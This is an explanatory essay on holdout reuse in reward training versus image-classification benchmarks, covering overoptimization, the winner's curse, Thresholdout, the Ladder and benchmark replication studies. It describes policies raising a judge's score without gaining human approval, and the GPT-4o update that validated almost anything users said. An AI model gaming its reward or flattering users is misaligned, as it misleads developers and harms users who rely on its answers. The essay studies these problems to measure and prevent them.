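# Is reusing a holdout more dangerous in reward training than in classification benchmarks?

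## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A holdout is a set of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to score or choose models. In image classification, people attach a correct label to each picture in a large collection, and developers set part of the collection aside and train models on the rest. Each model then labels the pictures set aside, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. This figure estimates the model's accuracy on all the pictures the same source could supply, which nobody can measure directly. For about a decade, researchers ranked image classifiers this way on two collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10.

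The substitution is safe the first time. It becomes doubtful under adaptive reuse, when developers consult the same holdout repeatedly and let earlier scores influence what they try next. Some of the changes they keep will suit only the particular pictures in the holdout. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that under statistical doctrine, test sets were supposed to be locked in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet for everyone to use. The damage was nonetheless small. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, found lower scores on them, and concluded that reuse was an unlikely explanation.

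It is unclear whether that reassurance extends to reward training. In reward training, developers train one model to imitate human preferences and then train a second model to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Human labels are expensive, so a team may reuse a small set of them many times.

### The reward-training loop

Many requests to a language model, such as a request for a condolence letter, have no single correct answer, though most people can say which of two letters is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common form of reward training, uses such comparisons.

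The loop begins with preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for one prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to supply the labels for OpenAI's InstructGPT. To save time, they asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, though pairs from one ranking overlap heavily and carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

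Developers then fit a judge to the pairs. A judge is a learned model that scores outputs in place of people. The term covers reward models, which developers train on preference pairs for this purpose, and general language models that receive instructions to grade. A reward model gives each output a number, and the usual formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

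Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A one-point lead for A means a chance of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

In the third step, the judge scores responses in place of people, so the prompts need no human labels. The policy is the model being trained to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. It writes a response to a prompt, the judge scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most teams subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started. Teams use it because the judge was trained on the starting policy's outputs, and optimization moves the policy towards kinds of output that were not in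 that training data (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*).

A checkpoint is a version of the policy saved during training. A run produces several, and somebody has to pick one. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) picked the best of five for each configuration it compared, using a Gemini model's verdicts on 1,000 validation prompts.

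Then the loop starts again. The chosen policy writes new outputs, people compare them, and developers fit a new judge to the new pairs, often together with the old ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the production version as "rarely a single pass". For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 generations of Meta's social chat models between January 2024 and September 2025, with new user conversations and annotations used for each update.

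### Three uses for human labels

Human labels kept out of training can be used to choose between judges, choose between checkpoints, or audit the judge. The labels must meet quite different requirements for each use.

Choosing between judges is the most like ImageNet. Developers hold out some preference pairs and count how often each candidate judge gives the higher score to the output the person preferred. The items and labels are fixed, and the judge is in effect a binary classifier. Ouyang and colleagues ran a version of this test by training judges on four groups of labellers and testing them on a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the labellers who supplied the training data. The training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even a very good judge would fall far short of 100%.

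Checkpoints are harder to compare because each one writes its own outputs, so developers can reuse the prompts but must buy new labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to several snapshots of Anthropic's policy and pick the better reply at each turn. They considered this the rigorous method, but slow and expensive. They also used a cheaper check that reused stored labels, counting how often the policy assigned a higher average log-probability to the preferred output of an old pair than to the rejected one. This check shows whether the policy ranks other models' outputs as people do, but it does not establish that people like the policy's own outputs.

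An audit checks whether the judge still agrees with people about the policy's current outputs. It requires human labels and judge scores for the same outputs, on the same scale. That includes treating ties the same way, since the choice of treatment can change the result. In a small blinded comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four language-model judges favoured a trained policy over its base model in 63.3% of cases, with 13.3% losses. The majority of human annotators, who were not experts, favoured it in 50.7%, with 8.7% losses and many more ties. The judges' win rate is therefore about 13 points higher. If a tie counts as half a win, the gap shrinks to about four points, and if ties are excluded, the human verdict is slightly more favourable than the judges'.

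### Why the judge is not a holdout

A holdout consists of labelled examples. In reward training, developers usually compute the judge's score on prompts the policy did not train on, but those prompts have no human labels. The only grades come from the judge, whose scores the policy has learned to raise. The judge's score is therefore not a holdout score, though discussions of reward training often treat it as one.

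*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, gives a clear example. In the last stage, the team trained a policy against an open reward model and every five steps plotted a "held-out reward-model score" on prompts from a different benchmark. They state that this score came from the same reward model they were optimizing against. A rising curve is evidence that the policy's gains carry over to new prompts, but it does not show whether people would consider them gains. The team used a different language model as judge for the final results, and the recipe involved no new human annotation.

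The underlying worry is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it, which is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend "to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The law does not settle whether reusing a holdout is more dangerous in reward training than in classification benchmarks, because ImageNet accuracy is also a measure that researchers optimized for years.

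Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization, which the law does not do. In overfitting, results on training data and held-out data diverge even though both use the same measure. In overoptimization, the policy really does improve by the judge's measure, but that measure is wrong, so further optimization raises the judge's score while human approval stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern using a large model in place of people. Lambert's lecture notes, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, add that the judge's score can rise on validation data as well, so fresh prompts alone do not expose the problem.

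Judge scores can still be useful for selecting models. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised models by judge score on validation prompts, and found that longer training raised both that score and human ratings even after validation loss had begun to worsen. A second judge can also help. Bai and colleagues split their preference pairs in half, fitted one judge to each half, and trained policies against only one of them. The two judges agreed early in training, but later the unused judge gave lower scores. The researchers called these experiments inconclusive, since two judges fitted to similar data may make the same errors.

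### Three errors that add up

A developer reports a judge's score for a policy on a reused set of prompts, but the rating that matters is the one people would give the policy's outputs on the prompts it now receives. The difference between the score and that rating has three parts.

Reuse error is the score on the reused items minus the expected score on fresh items from the same source, using the same measure. Coverage error is how much a score changes when the items come from an earlier or different source instead of the one that now matters. Judge error is the judge's average score minus the average human score for the same outputs, on the same scale.

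Suppose we compare a new policy with the old one and score the new policy by the share of prompts on which its output wins.

| Who decides, and on which prompts | Win rate | Drop from the row above | Name of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, reused prompts | 64% | | |
| Judge, fresh prompts from the same source | 61% | 3 points | Reuse error |
| Judge, prompts that now matter | 60% | 1 point | Coverage error |
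| People, prompts that now matter | 52% | 8 points | Judge error |

The total gap is 64 − 52 = 12 points, which equals the sum of the three errors, 3 + 1 + 8. The errors always add up to the total gap because each row starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate figures cancel. Individual errors can be negative, so a small total may include two large errors of opposite sign.

A developer can use this split to see which remedy would help. In the example, fresh prompts from the old source would remove three of the 12 points, and fresh prompts from the current source would remove four. The other eight would remain no matter how many new prompts were used, as long as the same judge scored the outputs. Having people score the outputs directly removes judge error, but reuse error and coverage error can remain.

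The first two terms follow Recht and colleagues, who divided the difference between old and new test scores into an adaptivity gap, which corresponds to reuse error, a distribution gap, which corresponds to coverage error, and a remainder due to chance in drawing the new test set. The table omits this remainder because its lower three rows are expected scores, but measured scores would include it. Judge error has no counterpart in their scheme because ImageNet accuracy compares a model's answer directly with a human label, with no learned model in between. The total gap can therefore be much larger in reward training than in classification even if reuse error is the same.

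Coverage error and judge error can be hard to tell apart in practice. Bai and colleagues found that their judge's scores on held-out prompts predicted much larger gains than crowdworkers reported. When they ran the judge on the actual conversations that the crowdworkers had rated, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. In those conversations, the competing models had written every earlier reply, whereas the earlier replies in the held-out prompts came from other models. By the definitions above, that part of the discrepancy was coverage error, but it would have looked like judge error without the second measurement.

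The definition of "the human score that matters" also has to specify which people give the score and under which instructions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it, since the model may have learned the quirks of that labelling process.

### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

A reused holdout can be dangerous in the sense that the reported score is higher than it would be on fresh items, so anyone who relies on it expects too much. This is the most literal meaning of "dangerous" and the easiest to measure.

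Reusing a holdout can also lead to a worse choice of model, which is a separate danger from an inflated score. In the invented example, the reported win rate is 12 points too high, but people still prefer the new policy 52% of the time, so replacing the old one was correct (leaving ties aside). Errors can lead to a worse choice when they differ between candidates. Suppose one checkpoint has a reported win rate of 64% and a human win rate of 52%, while another has 63% and 55%. The developer picks the first and loses three points of human approval. Had both reported rates been 12 points too high, the developer would have correctly picked the second. In classification, accuracy on the new ImageNet test set fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

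The last meaning of "more dangerous" is that a bad selection has worse consequences. A wrong ranking on a research benchmark may mislead other researchers for a while, whereas a wrongly chosen chat policy may go straight to the public. Lambert's lecture describes the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and rolled back three days later because the model would validate almost anything a user said. Offline tests had looked good and users in trial comparisons had preferred the new version, but no test measured sycophancy. The episode shows the harm a bad selection can do, but it is weak evidence about reuse, since the model would probably have scored just as well on fresh prompts with the same measures.

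The harm from choosing a bad model also depends on what further testing it gets before wide release. Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day controlled trial with real users for each newly deployed model, and seven of eight improved on the baseline. The eighth did not, although it had also passed the offline evaluation, and the trial gave the team a chance to discover this before relying on the model further.

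The answer can differ between these meanings. Mistakes in reward training could do more harm, because the trained models reach users quickly and generate the outputs for the next round of labels, even if reusing a human-labeled holdout inflates scores no more than it did for ImageNet.

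## How reusing a holdout inflates its score

Any score on a finite holdout is partly luck. Suppose a judge agrees with human preferences on 70% of all the pairs a source could supply. On a sample of 500 pairs, it might score 68% or 72%, depending on which pairs were drawn. For true accuracy p and n independent items, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which never exceeds 1/(2√n). That limit is 2.2 percentage points for 500 items and 0.22 points for 50,000, the number of images in ImageNet's validation set.

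If developers pick a candidate before they look at the holdout, chance errors in its score cancel on average, so the expected reuse error is zero. The score can become inflated when holdout scores influence the pick. The calculation is the same for images and preference pairs except for the number of holdout items, n, which may be 500 or fewer in a small set of human judgements.

### The best of many candidates

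Suppose developers score k candidates on the holdout and keep the one with the highest score. The winner tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score is too high on average. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. If the developers fixed all k candidates in advance and each item counts as 0 or 1, then

expected inflation of the best score ≤ √(ln k / (2n))

With 1,000 candidates, ln k is about 6.9, so the limit is 0.8 points at n = 50,000 and 8.3 points at n = 500.

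The size of the holdout matters far more than the number of candidates. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles ln k, which raises the limit at 500 items from 8.3 to only 11.8 points. Shrinking the holdout to a hundredth of its size multiplies the limit by ten. If 1,000 candidates all guess at random and independently, the winner's expected inflation at 500 items is about 7.2 points, fairly close to the 8.3-point limit. Real candidates usually make many of the same mistakes, so their chance errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

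In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) set out a closely related calculation for machine learning competitions that covers all the scores at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one score misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that any of k candidates' scores misses by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 candidates, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 1.0 point of the truth at n = 50,000, or within 10.3 points at n = 500. The number of candidates has so little effect because the exponential term shrinks very fast as ε grows, so a slightly larger ε makes up for a much larger k.

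### Why adaptive choice breaks the calculation

The union bound requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the holdout. Adaptive reuse rules out such a list because the developer designs each candidate after seeing the earlier scores. The bound would have to cover every candidate the developer might have submitted if the scores had been different.

That number grows very quickly. A score on 500 items can take 501 values, so the developer's second candidate could be any of 501, the third any of 501², and the thousandth any of 501⁹⁹⁹. The logarithm of that last number is about 6,200, compared with 6.9 for a fixed list of 1,000. With 6,200, the first formula gives a limit of 249 points, which rules nothing out because scores span only 100 points. The same calculation for 50,000 items gives a limit of 33 points.

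This way of counting is pessimistic, since most developers would react the same way to scores of 71.2% and 71.4%. But theorists have shown that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Leaderboards* (So, 2017) measures this difficulty by the number of items needed to keep k scores accurate. The number grows with log k for fixed candidates, but for adaptive ones it grows at least as fast as √k if the method has to run in reasonable time and standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

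### Gaining score without learning anything

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises a leaderboard score without using the items. Each item has one of two labels, and the attacker sees only the overall accuracy of each submission. The attacker submits k lists of random labels, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by chance. The attacker keeps those lists, takes a majority vote among them on each item, and submits the result.

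The vote works because each list that scored above 50% matches the true labels on slightly more than half of the holdout items. At n = 500, the lists that the attacker keeps have an expected accuracy of only about 51.8%, but their errors are independent, so a majority vote of about 500 such lists is right on roughly 79% of the holdout items. On fresh items the same procedure still gets 50%, because the scores carried no information about those labels. The reuse error is therefore about 29 points.

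| Random submissions | Holdout items | Limit for the best of a fixed list | Expected inflation from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.0 point | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 8.3 points | 29 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 9.6 points | 49 points |

The inflation from the vote grows roughly with √(k/n) until it approaches the 50-point ceiling, whereas the limit for a fixed list grows with √(ln k / n). The attack also needs very little adaptivity, because the attacker can write all the random lists in advance and only the final submission depends on any score.

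Blum and Hardt tested the attack in a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. That score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near chance. Rounding the published scores does not help much, because the attack still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of items in the holdout. For 500 items, that is 4.5 points. Kaggle, whose contests they studied, rounded to five decimal places.

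The attack would work unchanged on a holdout of preference pairs, because those labels are also binary. No sensible team would submit random labels, but a team might train many variants of a judge, keep those that beat the baseline on the holdout, and average them. If the variants differ mostly by chance, this is a mild version of the attack, and testing the average on the same holdout would not reveal that its score is inflated.

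### Measuring how much a choice depends on luck

The number of submissions is a poor guide to the danger, since picking the best of 1,000 fixed candidates and running the attack involve almost the same number. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, instead measure how strongly the final choice depends on the luck in the scores. Their bound is

size of the expected reuse error ≤ σ·√(2I)

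Here σ describes how much a single score varies from sample to sample. For an average of n items, each scored 0 or 1, σ can be set to 1/(2√n). I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). I is zero if the developer would have chosen the same way regardless of the scores, and it rises as the choice depends more on which items happened to be in the holdout.

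The first formula follows in two steps. A choice among k candidates can carry at most ln k nats, so we can replace I with ln k. Substituting σ = 1/(2√n) then gives

(1/(2√n))·√(2 ln k) = √(ln k / (2n))

Reusing a holdout is safer when the candidates differ a lot than when they are nearly tied, and the more general bound can then give a lower limit than the first formula. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates would win on 90% of all samples, with the other 999 sharing the remaining 10% equally. The choice then carries only about one nat of information instead of 6.9, and the limit at 500 items falls from 8.3 points to 3.2. Russo and Zou simulated a similar case, in which one of 1,000 candidates had a real lead, and found that the bias shrank as the lead grew.

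The inflation also depends on what the researcher bases the choice on. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who picks the measurement with the largest sample variance and reports its average. With normally distributed data, the sample variance is independent of the error in the average, so the reported average is unbiased even though the researcher used the data to choose.

Information from successive looks at the holdout adds up. In the majority-vote attack, the final submission depends on whether each of 1,000 random lists scored above 50%. Those 1,000 yes-or-no results can carry up to 1,000 bits (693 nats) of information, about 100 times as much as the choice of one candidate from 1,000. At n = 50,000, the upper bound on inflation is then 8.3 points, and the attack inflates the score by 3.2.

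The bound assumes that extreme scores are rare, which is true of accuracies. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the approach to quantities with more frequent extreme values, where other measures of dependence work better than mutual information.

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, concludes from this line of research that limiting the information revealed by earlier analyses controls the bias in later ones. Adding noise to the answers or giving fewer of them limits this information.

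### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, began the formal study of adaptive reuse. They proved that a sample can support accurate answers to a number of adaptive questions that grows exponentially with its size, though their method for doing so takes too long to run in practice. The next year, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offered a practical method for a slightly easier problem. Developers can study the training data freely, but they can consult the holdout only through an algorithm named Thresholdout. For each candidate, the algorithm takes these steps:

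1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. Compare the gap between the two averages with a threshold, such as one point, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, return the training average. The developer learns only that the two averages are close.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, return the holdout average with fresh noise added, and subtract one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

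Suppose a judge agrees with people on 74% of the training pairs and 73.6% of the holdout pairs. The algorithm would normally return 74%. If another judge has memorized much of its training data and scores 85% on the training pairs but 72% on the holdout, the algorithm returns something near 72% and deducts one from the budget. A developer whose candidates rarely overfit the training data can therefore query the holdout many times.

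The noise gives the algorithm a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. This property means that replacing any single item in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer. The majority-vote attack relies on extracting a little information about every label, and noise of the right size hides that information while leaving the average fairly accurate.

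In a simplified model with normally distributed scores, Russo and Zou calculated that the error after k adaptive questions can grow in proportion to √k without noise, but at most in proportion to the fourth root of k with suitable noise. For 1,000 questions, those factors are about 32 and 5.6. Hardt (2015) writes in *The reusable holdout* that, in practice, the number of times developers can use the holdout grows roughly as the square of the number of items in it. He adds that the problem also arises outside competitions, since companies repeatedly use internal benchmarks to test changes before deploying them.

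The holdouts that matter here are too small for the formal guarantee to apply. If a developer wants 1,000 answers that are all within 10 points of the truth, with 95% probability, and sets a budget of one, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 1.7 million holdout items. They chose simple constants over the tightest possible ones, so the method may well work with fewer items, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a holdout of 500, or even 50,000.

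### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt made the problem easier by requiring an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, compares each new submission's holdout score with the best published score. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, such as five points, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the developer learns only that the submission did not beat that score by more than the step.

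The protection comes from how rarely the published score changes. With a step of five points, it can improve only about 20 times between 0% and 100%. We can describe the whole history of 1,000 submissions by recording only when the score improved and what each new score was, which takes about 360 bits by Blum and Hardt's count. Recording 1,000 exact scores on a holdout of 50,000 items would take more than 15,000 bits. Because the record is so short, there are far fewer candidates the developer could have ended up with, and a union bound over them becomes useful again.

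A larger step reveals less about the holdout but hides more real progress. With the best step size, the error of the published score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For k = 1,000 submissions, ignoring the constant, this bound is about 0.07 at n = 50,000 and 0.30 at n = 500.

The guarantee also assumes that each developer has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten teams in a company each ran their own Ladder on the same preference pairs and shared what they learned, they would need about ten times as many pairs.

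Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the algorithm by adding noise to the comparison and to the published score. He also devised a stronger attack, which uses easy items whose labels a developer may already know. By getting more of these right with each submission, the attacker keeps beating the previous best score and so keeps receiving feedback. The attack did serious damage to the original Ladder, but in simulations noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralized it. That noise is 1.3 points for a holdout of 50,000 items, but 13 points for a holdout of 500, which would hide most of the differences developers want to measure.

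| Guarantee for 1,000 candidates | n = 50,000 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, all scores, 95% confidence | 1.0 point | 10 points |
| Ladder, ignoring constants | 7 points | 30 points |
| Ladder, with constants and 95% confidence | about 10 points | about 45 points |
| Hardt's noisy Ladder, ignoring constants | 5 points | 30 points |

A judge that guesses at random agrees with the human label half the time, so a guarantee that a published accuracy is within 45 points of the truth is too loose to tell a guessing judge from a nearly perfect one. Adding noise to the Ladder improves the rate at 50,000 items but makes no visible difference at 500.

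A better algorithm could close only part of the gap. Blum and Hardt proved that in the worst case no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n), even when the developers fix all the candidates in advance. Reducing it further requires more labelled items.

### Worst cases and ordinary practice

These guarantees hold for any developer, including one who is trying to break the leaderboard. A guarantee of 30 points therefore means only that the proof cannot rule out an error of that size, not that we should expect one. The hardness results are even further from ordinary practice, because they involve an adversary who already knows the true distribution of the data and so would not need a holdout. Russo and Zou similarly argue that most analysts are much less adversarial than the worst case because they want to find real effects.

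Blum and Hardt found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions and 3,600 public labels. Recomputing the leaderboard with the Ladder hardly changed the ranking. They suggest that developers who use the holdout only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves, an explanation that could apply to other benchmarks.

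The same habit would protect a team that chooses between judges, but the team would miss more real improvements. Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two candidates, calculated item by item, rather than a fixed step. They call this rule a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated testing. If two judges disagree on 10% of pairs, the new judge must lead by about 0.14 points on a holdout of 50,000 pairs, but by 1.4 points on a holdout of 500. A team with 500 pairs will therefore miss many real one-point improvements if it follows the rule, but will often select noise if it accepts every one-point gain.

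Even a perfect version of either protection would remove only reuse error and leave coverage error and judge error at their full size.

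## Why classification benchmarks showed little overfitting

In the worst case, reusing a holdout could inflate a score by many points, but the worst-case results don't show how much it does in ordinary practice. To measure that, researchers need fresh items from the same source as the old ones. They have collected new items, recovered lost ones, and used the hidden half of a competition's test set.

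### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedures for building CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. They then paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures showing a given object, and kept 10,000 of those pictures.

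Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. A drop for one model could come from either reuse error or coverage error, so the team looked at how the drop varied across a decade of models. Developers of later models had seen more scores on the old images. If reuse had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, and a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy should have flattened at the top. The fitted lines were instead steeper than one-for-one:

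CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model on the old images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
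| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The slopes are strong evidence against severe overfitting, but part of their steepness comes from the percentage scale. When a test gets harder by the same amount for every model, a model at 98% loses fewer points than one at 86%. Recht and colleagues model this by giving each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and converting accuracies to positions on a bell curve (the probit scale). If we convert the accuracies in the table to that scale, both CIFAR-10 models fall by about 0.45, so a uniformly harder test would explain the slope of 1.69, with no sign of an extra loss for the best model. On ImageNet, the best model falls by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. A reuse error of about 1.5 points in the best model could explain that difference, but so could a wider spread of difficulty in the new images.

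The labelling process probably made the new images harder. For each image, the team recorded the share of workers who had selected it as showing the object. This share averaged 0.71 for the original ImageNet images and 0.73 for the main new set, which the team had matched to the originals on this measure. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set than on the original images. It was only 3.2 points lower on a second set, limited to images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on a third, made up of the most often selected images. All three new sets came from the same pool of photographs and had correct labels, yet accuracy varied by 14 points between them. This variation is coverage error, and it is far larger than any reuse error these data could contain.

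Reuse might still have made every model lose about the same number of points, which would leave the slope and the ranking unchanged. Recht and colleagues point out that testing this would probably require new items from exactly the same source.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994, comes close to providing such items. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the original image processing, partly from old code, well enough to match the released digits to their sources. This let them recreate the other 50,000, which nobody had used in 25 years of experiments.

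Every method had a slightly higher error rate on the new digits than on the old ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier went from 2.95% to 3.19%, a small neural network called LeNet-5 from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model in the study from 0.24% to 0.32%. The methods ranked in nearly the same order on both sets of digits, and the best model stayed the best.

The general rise in error could be the uniform loss that Recht and colleagues could not rule out, but it is small, between 0.08 and 0.41 points across the models in the paper's tables. Reuse may not explain all of it. The nearest-neighbour method has only one setting to tune, which leaves little room for overfitting, and its error still rose by 0.24 points, although a difference that small could be due to chance. The released digits were also not a perfectly random sample, since only 48 people wrote almost half of them.

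### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions provide a cleaner comparison because the organizers usually split each test set at random. The public leaderboard shows scores on one part during the contest, and scores on the other part decide the winner. A random split introduces no coverage error, so the public score minus the final score reflects only reuse error and chance.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34 contests that measured accuracy, the average difference was within about two points, with positive and negative differences roughly balanced.

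An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% by public score. In the contest with the most submissions (35,247), which had almost 250,000 public test items, public and final scores still agreed closely. Public scores were about one point higher than final scores in a contest to predict insurance purchases, and lower by a similar amount in a speech recognition contest.

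Roelofs and colleagues then calculated how often gaps of the observed size would arise if each submission's errors were split at random between the two parts of the test set. In most of the contests they examined in detail, surprisingly large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as reuse would produce. But chance tends to give similar submissions similar gaps, which makes clusters of large gaps more likely, and with test sets this large even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. They concluded that some mild overfitting may have occurred without changing which submissions ranked near the top.

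Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger average differences, and these exceptions are more relevant to small holdouts. One did not split its data properly at random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but these were brain recordings from only seven people and so were far from independent. The other three had a public or final test set of just 90, 100 or 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as flawed contests rather than examples of adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable, since a score on 100 items has a standard deviation of up to five points even without reuse. But it means the study provides almost no evidence about holdouts of a few hundred items. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting.

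### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Those studies inferred the effect of reuse from models that other people had built. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested this effect in a controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run, they trained 30 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They then selected the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy, and measured how much higher the second scored on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of five datasets, training 36,000 models in total.

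The first winner's test score is unbiased because the test set played no part in choosing it. If both winners are equally good on fresh data, the gap between their test scores is the average reuse error. The researchers checked this assumption for CIFAR-10 using the 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues, and the two kinds of winner scored the same within the noise.

| Dataset | Items available | Average gap, by architecture | Runs with no gap | Changes in ranking |
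|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 points | 48% | None |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 points | 41% | None |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 points | 13% | One adjacent pair |

Runs with no gap nearly always had the same winner on both sets. The gaps on MRPC were about ten times as large as those on CIFAR-10. MRPC has about a fifteenth as many items, which alone would make chance errors about four times as large if the team split both datasets in the same proportions. Lower accuracy and less stable training could account for the rest. On MRPC, the gap was roughly as large as the variation from rerunning the whole procedure with different data splits and random seeds, while on CIFAR-10 it was about half as large.

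The two MRPC models that swapped places differed by only 0.3 points. The rankings compare models that were all tuned in the same way, but a developer who tunes on the test set gains an unfair advantage over one who does not. On MRPC, the language model RoBERTa averaged 87.1% when tuned on the test set, while DeBERTa, the better model, averaged 86.2% when tuned on validation data.

Fregonara and colleagues warn that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set. It chooses each trial without using earlier results, so the experiment measures the winner's curse and involves almost no adaptive choice. Methods that learn from earlier scores, including a person adjusting settings by hand, could produce larger gaps. Thirty trials is also a small number, and a single search does not capture the overfitting that can accumulate when many teams use the same test set for years. When they repeated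 one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 trials, the same configuration won on both the validation and test sets in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 in the original experiment. But the repeat also used larger validation and test sets, which would have offset some of the effect of the longer search.

### Why selection had little noise to exploit

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Developers may react only to clear improvements, as Blum and Hardt suggested, and a test set with many classes may be harder to overfit. Recht and colleagues add that ordinary training methods can reach only a small share of the models a network could represent.

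Yadav and Bottou point to the advantage of comparing models on the same items. Suppose model A makes 200 errors on 10,000 items and model B makes 170. Looked at separately, the two error rates have overlapping margins of uncertainty. But the items that both models get right or both get wrong cannot affect the comparison. If A alone fails on 40 items and B alone fails on 10, the test is whether

40 − 10 ≥ z·√(40 + 10)

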